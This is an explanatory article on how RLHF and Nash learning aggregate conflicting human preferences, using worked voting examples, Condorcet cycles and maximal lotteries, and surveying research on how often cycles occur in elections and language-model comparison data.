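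RLHF does much worse under the constraint. Its distortion can grow exponentially in s, and if developers don't draw the two responses in each comparison independently, the distortion has no upper limit at any fixed s. The construction uses three responses, a, b and c. In an example with s = 10, almost everyone has a utility of 1 for c, 0.1 for a and 0 for b, while two people in 10,000 have a utility of 1 for b and 0 for the others. The average utility of a is 500 times that of b. But b beats c slightly more often than a does, 2.5 times in 10,000 compared with 2.2, because those two people nearly always choose b.

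If almost every comparison involves c, the fitted reward is therefore higher for b than for a. Suppose the reference policy almost never produces c and splits nearly all its probability equally between a and b. A KL limit of ln 2 then lets training move all of that probability to either a or b, but not to c. RLHF moves it to b. Nash learning moves it to a, because it compares a and b directly, as the responses its opponent can produce, and 73% of people prefer a.

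The example depends on an extreme mismatch in which people almost always judge a response that the model almost never gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large RLHF's distortion can be when the compared responses come from the reference policy.

Distortion describes the worst case, so it doesn't determine which method is better for a particular group. In the colour vote, if the three blue supporters like red almost as much as blue, red has the higher average utility, but the maximal lottery still always chooses blue.

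## When majorities run in a cycle and there is no Condorcet winner

One changed ballot is enough to remove the Condorcet winner from the dinner vote. Suppose Ben, who ranked pie last, moves it above curry:

- Ann: curry, then soup, then pie
- Ben: soup, then pie, then curry
- Cho: pie, then curry, then soup

Now two of the three people prefer curry to soup, two prefer soup to pie, and two prefer pie to curry. Each person has a consistent ranking, but the majority preferences form a cycle, which is known as Condorcet's paradox. Whichever dish the model suggests, there is another dish that two of the three people prefer.

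All three senses of Condorcet consistency apply only when there is a Condorcet winner, so every rule satisfies them here. But the model still has to answer the prompt, so each rule must return a distribution over the dishes.

### A cycle in which the votes cancel out

Each dish gets two thirds of the votes against one rival and one third against the other. If people compare every pair equally often, all three Borda scores are 0.5 and all three fitted rewards are equal, even though every pairwise vote was two to one. The Gibbs formula then multiplies every reference probability by the same factor, so the optimal policy equals the reference policy at every β. A model that suggested curry 10% of the time, soup 30% and pie 60% before training suggests them at the same rates afterwards.

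Dong and colleagues use the same cycle as an example of votes that no reward can fit. Each two-to-one result would require a reward gap of ln 2. The three gaps would then add up to 3 ln 2, or about 2.08, around the cycle, but reward gaps around a cycle always add up to zero.

The maximal lottery, which no other distribution beats in expected majority margin, gives each dish a probability of one third. The Gibbs policy matches it only if the reference policy is uniform. With the pie-heavy reference policy, 58% of people would prefer soup to a dish drawn from the trained model, counting a draw of soup as half a preference for soup. Nash learning with a KL penalty would move away from that reference policy, and each dish's probability would approach one third as the penalty shrinks.

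The votes cancel out only when the responses are sampled evenly. If the pie-heavy reference policy also generates the responses that people compare, the weighted Borda scores are 0.58 for soup, 0.47 for pie and 0.45 for curry. The optimal policy then converges to soup as β tends to 0. Soup wins because it beats pie, which the reference policy generates most often.

### An uneven cycle

Suppose the majorities among three responses are unequal, with 90% of people preferring a to b, 60% preferring b to c, and 60% preferring c to a. With even sampling, the Borda scores are 0.65 for a, 0.5 for c and 0.35 for b. The fitted rewards, with c's set to 0, are 0.417 for a and −0.417 for b.

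When majorities form a cycle, any reward must rank at least one pair against the majority. These rewards do so for two pairs, because they put a above c and c above b. As β tends to 0, the policy converges to a, although 60% of people prefer c to a. The table assumes a uniform reference policy.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibbs policy, β = 1 | 48% | 21% | 31% |
| Gibbs policy, β = 0.25 | 82% | 3% | 15% |
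| Gibbs policy, β = 0.1 | 98% | under 0.1% | 2% |
| Maximal lottery | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

To check the lottery, work out how often a random person prefers a draw from it to each fixed response, counting identical draws as half:

- against a: (1/6)·0.5 + (1/6)·0.1 + (2/3)·0.6 = 0.5
- against b: (1/6)·0.9 + (1/6)·0.5 + (2/3)·0.4 = 0.5
- against c: (1/6)·0.4 + (1/6)·0.6 + (2/3)·0.5 = 0.5

No response beats the lottery, so no mixture of responses does either.

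The lottery gives c the highest probability, even though c's Borda score is only average. Only b beats c, by 20 percentage points, and b loses to a by 80. The lottery therefore needs to play a only once for every four times it plays c to make an opponent who plays b break even. In any cycle of three, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, and c's is highest because the margin between a and b is the largest.

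If only 60% of people preferred a to b, the lottery would give each response a probability of one third. Raising that share to 90% makes a more popular but, strangely, halves its probability. The Gibbs policy instead raises a's probability, which many people would find more sensible. Average results also favor a, which wins 65% of the time against a random choice of the other two responses, while a draw from the lottery averages only 50%. The lottery's advantage is that no alternative has a majority over it.

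The sampling of pairs again determines which response gets the highest reward. Response a gets a higher reward than c if b makes up more than one sixth of the sampled responses, c gets a higher reward than b if a makes up more than one sixth, and b gets a higher reward than a if c makes up more than two thirds. Each threshold is the probability that the maximal lottery assigns to that response. If developers sampled responses with these probabilities, all three rewards would be equal and training would leave the reference policy unchanged.

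These shares could not come from people who all have consistent rankings. A ranking can agree with at most two of the statements "a over b", "b over c" and "c over a", so the three shares can add up to at most 2. Here they add up to 2.1, which means that at least one person in ten must choose in a circle. Five consistent people can produce a slightly milder version, in which 80% prefer a to b:

- 2 people: a, then b, then c
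- 2 people: c, then a, then b
- 1 person: b, then c, then a

The Gibbs policy still converges to a, and the maximal lottery gives a and b one fifth each and c three fifths.

### Cycles among random rankings

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, study how likely such cycles are. They say a reward function represents the majority's preferences if it gives y a higher reward than z whenever a majority prefers y to z. They prove that if no pair is tied, such a function exists exactly when there is no cycle. Without a cycle, the majority's preferences rank all the responses, and any reward function that decreases down the ranking represents them.

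To find out whether majorities run in a cycle, we only need to check the responses three at a time, because any longer cycle can be shortened. Suppose a cycle of four or more responses begins with x beating y and y beating z. If z beats x, these three form a shorter cycle. If x beats z, leaving out y gives a shorter one.

The theorem describes what a reward could represent, which may differ from what training produces. The vote over red, green and blue has no cycle, but the fitted rewards still put red above blue. A cycle also doesn't always stop RLHF from finding a Condorcet winner. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, three responses form a cycle, and a fourth beats each of them with between 51% and 53% of the votes. No reward can represent all these majorities, but the fourth response also has the highest Borda score, so the policy converges to it under even sampling.

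Liu and colleagues use two models to estimate how common cycles are. In both, each of m people ranks all n responses at random, independently of everyone else.

- Impartial culture: every possible ranking is equally likely.
- The Luce model: each response has a positive weight, which is the same for everyone. A person picks their first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then their second choice from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on.

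In the Luce model, the weights must stay between two fixed positive bounds as the number of responses grows. Impartial culture is the special case of equal weights.

For three or more people, a cycle occurs in both models with probability at least 1 − c₁·exp(−c₂·n), where n is the number of responses and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. A cycle therefore becomes almost certain as n grows. In the Luce model, the constants depend on the number of people and the bounds on the weights.

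The probability of a Condorcet winner tends to zero more slowly, like n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉) if we ignore logarithmic factors, where m is the number of people and ⌈m/2⌉ is half of m, rounded up. That is 1/√n for three people, n^(−2/3) for five and 1/n for any even number. Lisa Sauermann had already found this rate for impartial culture with an odd number of people, and Liu and colleagues extend it to unequal weights. The probability still tends to zero if a limited minority, such as one person in five or 49 in 101, have arbitrary rankings, provided these are independent of the other people's rankings.

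These limits apply when the number of annotators is fixed and the number of responses grows. If the number of annotators grows instead, a cycle becomes almost impossible in the Luce model with unequal weights. Dong and colleagues misstate the theorem when they write that a cycle becomes almost certain as the pool of annotators grows.

Under the Luce model, a person ranks y above z with probability λ_y/(λ_y + λ_z), where λ_y and λ_z are the weights of the two responses. This is the Bradley–Terry model with rewards equal to the logarithms of the weights. The population therefore has no cycle, and if one response has the largest weight, it is the population's Condorcet winner. Cycles appear in small random samples because their majorities can differ from the population's. If the number of responses is fixed and all the weights are different, asking more people makes a cycle less likely.

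For example, weights of 4 for curry, 2 for soup and 1 for pie give the same head-to-head shares as the fifteen diners whose votes fitted the Bradley–Terry model. If three people are drawn from this model, their majority preferences form a cycle 2.5% of the time. With 101 people, this happens less than 0.1% of the time.

Under impartial culture, the population is evenly split on every pair of responses, so asking more people doesn't reveal a winner. With three responses, the probability of a cycle rises from 5.6% for three people to a limit of 8.8% as more people are asked. The number of responses has a much larger effect. With 25 people, there is no Condorcet winner about 8% of the time among three responses and 48% among ten.

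Liu and colleagues' simulations match their rate for the probability of a Condorcet winner. But their explicit upper bound is too loose to use for a realistic number of responses. For three people with equal weights, it falls below 1 only above about 10³⁰ responses.

### When Nash learning mixes its answers

Without a KL penalty, Nash learning always gives the Condorcet winner if there is one. Liu and colleagues prove that if there is none and no two responses are tied, it randomises among at least three responses. They conclude that Nash learning is likely to preserve minority preferences, whereas strongly optimised RLHF tends to settle on a single response.

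Mixing still does not guarantee minorities a fair share. In the vote with five consistent people, 40% put a first, but the maximal lottery picks a only 20% of the time. Whether Nash learning mixes depends on the pattern of majorities rather than on how many people disagree, so even the favourite of a 49% minority can get zero probability.

The mixture does satisfy an extension of Condorcet's test. Liu and colleagues call the smallest group of responses whose members all beat every response outside it the Condorcet winning set. If there is a Condorcet winner, the set contains only that response. They prove that the mixture never chooses a response outside the set. RLHF has no such guarantee, since in the colour vote the set contains only blue and RLHF converges to red.

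The lottery may give some members of the group zero probability. In another of their examples, three responses form a symmetric two-to-one cycle, and a fourth beats the first by two to one but loses to the other two by the same margin. The lottery gives the first three responses a probability of one third each and the fourth zero, because the fourth wins only 44% of the time against that mixture. The model would then give the first response a third of the time and never the fourth, although two thirds of people prefer the fourth to the first.

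### Cycles in real elections

Voters don't rank candidates at random, and cycles are much rarer in elections than the random models suggest. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, used surveys from 253 national elections in 59 countries and converted each respondent's ratings of parties or candidates into a ranking. They found only one election in which a cycle left no Condorcet winner, the 2011 presidential election in Peru. That cycle disappeared when they weighted the respondents to correct for under-represented groups. Of the 8,099 sets of three parties or candidates, only five formed a cycle.

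They argue that cycles are unlikely even when votes are close, because voters' preferences largely follow ideology and parties in the middle are less likely than those on either side to come last. In the 2017 Dutch survey, the Condorcet winner led one rival by only 15 respondents out of 938, and that rival led a third party by only 8. Reversing both results would create a cycle. But only about 5% of respondents had the ranking that would help reverse both at once, so random variation in the sample was very unlikely to produce a cycle.

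Actual ballots give similar results. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) found a Condorcet winner in 536 of 538 ranked elections in the United States, 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish council elections and all 328 Australian elections they examined, but in only 74% of 22,309 polls from a free internet voting service. The polls with a winner were much smaller than the public elections, averaging 33 ballots and nine options. Some of the polls without one may have had ties rather than cycles. Andrew Myers, who runs the service, found cycles in 17% of an earlier set of polls with at least 10 votes, but in only 2.1% of those with at least 100.

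How often a Condorcet winner exists also depends on what is being ranked. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) covers many kinds of rankings, including sports results, and reports a Condorcet winner in 86% of them, but in only 37% of the rankings of cities. Another 28% of the city rankings had an option that lost to no other but tied with at least one, so ties explain part of the shortfall.

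Evenly sampled comparisons give the Borda winner the highest reward, so for RLHF it also matters how often the Borda winner is the Condorcet winner. In Barbaro and Kurella's elections, 93.4% of Borda winners were also Condorcet winners. Conflicts like the one between red and blue therefore occurred in about one election in fifteen, much more often than cycles.

### Votes on language models' answers

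Chatbot Arena's votes on language models' answers are more direct evidence about answers to a prompt than elections between parties are. In *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026) examined several tables of vote shares for language models, including Chatbot Arena's. Every table had a Condorcet winner, but cycles among the other models were common. In a comparison on tasks with images, Gemini 2.5 Pro Exp beat all its rivals, while Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which beat Gemini 2.0 Flash.

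*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) reports a similar cycle among three weaker models in an early Chatbot Arena dataset. That dataset had 33,000 conversations and 20 models, an average of about 174 votes per pair. This gives a standard error of nearly 4 percentage points for a pair's vote share, so chance could have produced a cycle among models of similar quality.

In both cases the candidates are whole models, and the vote shares are averages over many prompts. One model can beat all others on average even if the answers to many individual prompts form cycles. Models with different strengths can also form a cycle even when every prompt has a clear winner.

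*Close and Sort* (2026) found cycles in 1,249 of 3,600 sets of comparisons, or 35%, but the judges were language models. When it replaced each set's table of results with a simpler approximation, only 118 tables contained a cycle, so many of the original cycles may come from small irregularities. A table with a cycle can still have a Condorcet winner.

*Diverging Preferences* (2024) analyses two other datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people judge each item. These datasets are useful for measuring disagreement, but they can't be used to find majority cycles, because each item contains only two responses and a cycle needs at least three.

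*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) and *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) do use cycles among responses to the same prompt, but the researchers constructed them from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that rates responses on criteria such as honesty and helpfulness. They changed the criterion from one pair to the next, so response A might beat B on honesty, B beat C on helpfulness, and C beat A on truthfulness. These datasets test whether a preference model can learn a cycle. They also suggest how one person's preferences could form a cycle, as some people's must in the uneven example, but they don't measure how often this happens.

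In the HelpSteer simulations by Chen and colleagues, strongly transitive votes outnumbered votes with cycles by about 40 to one. This is the closest thing to a count of cycles for individual prompts, but the ratio is rough because the votes came from ratings rather than direct comparisons. To measure it properly, many people would need to compare every pair in the same set of answers.

Until someone collects such data, the best guess about how often a Condorcet winner exists depends on how many people vote and what they compare. If a large group chooses between a few clearly different answers, there is probably a winner most of the time, as in public elections. If three or five people judge dozens of similar texts, there may often be no winner, because small differences in wording can split them almost at random. A larger group or broader categories of answer could then reveal one.
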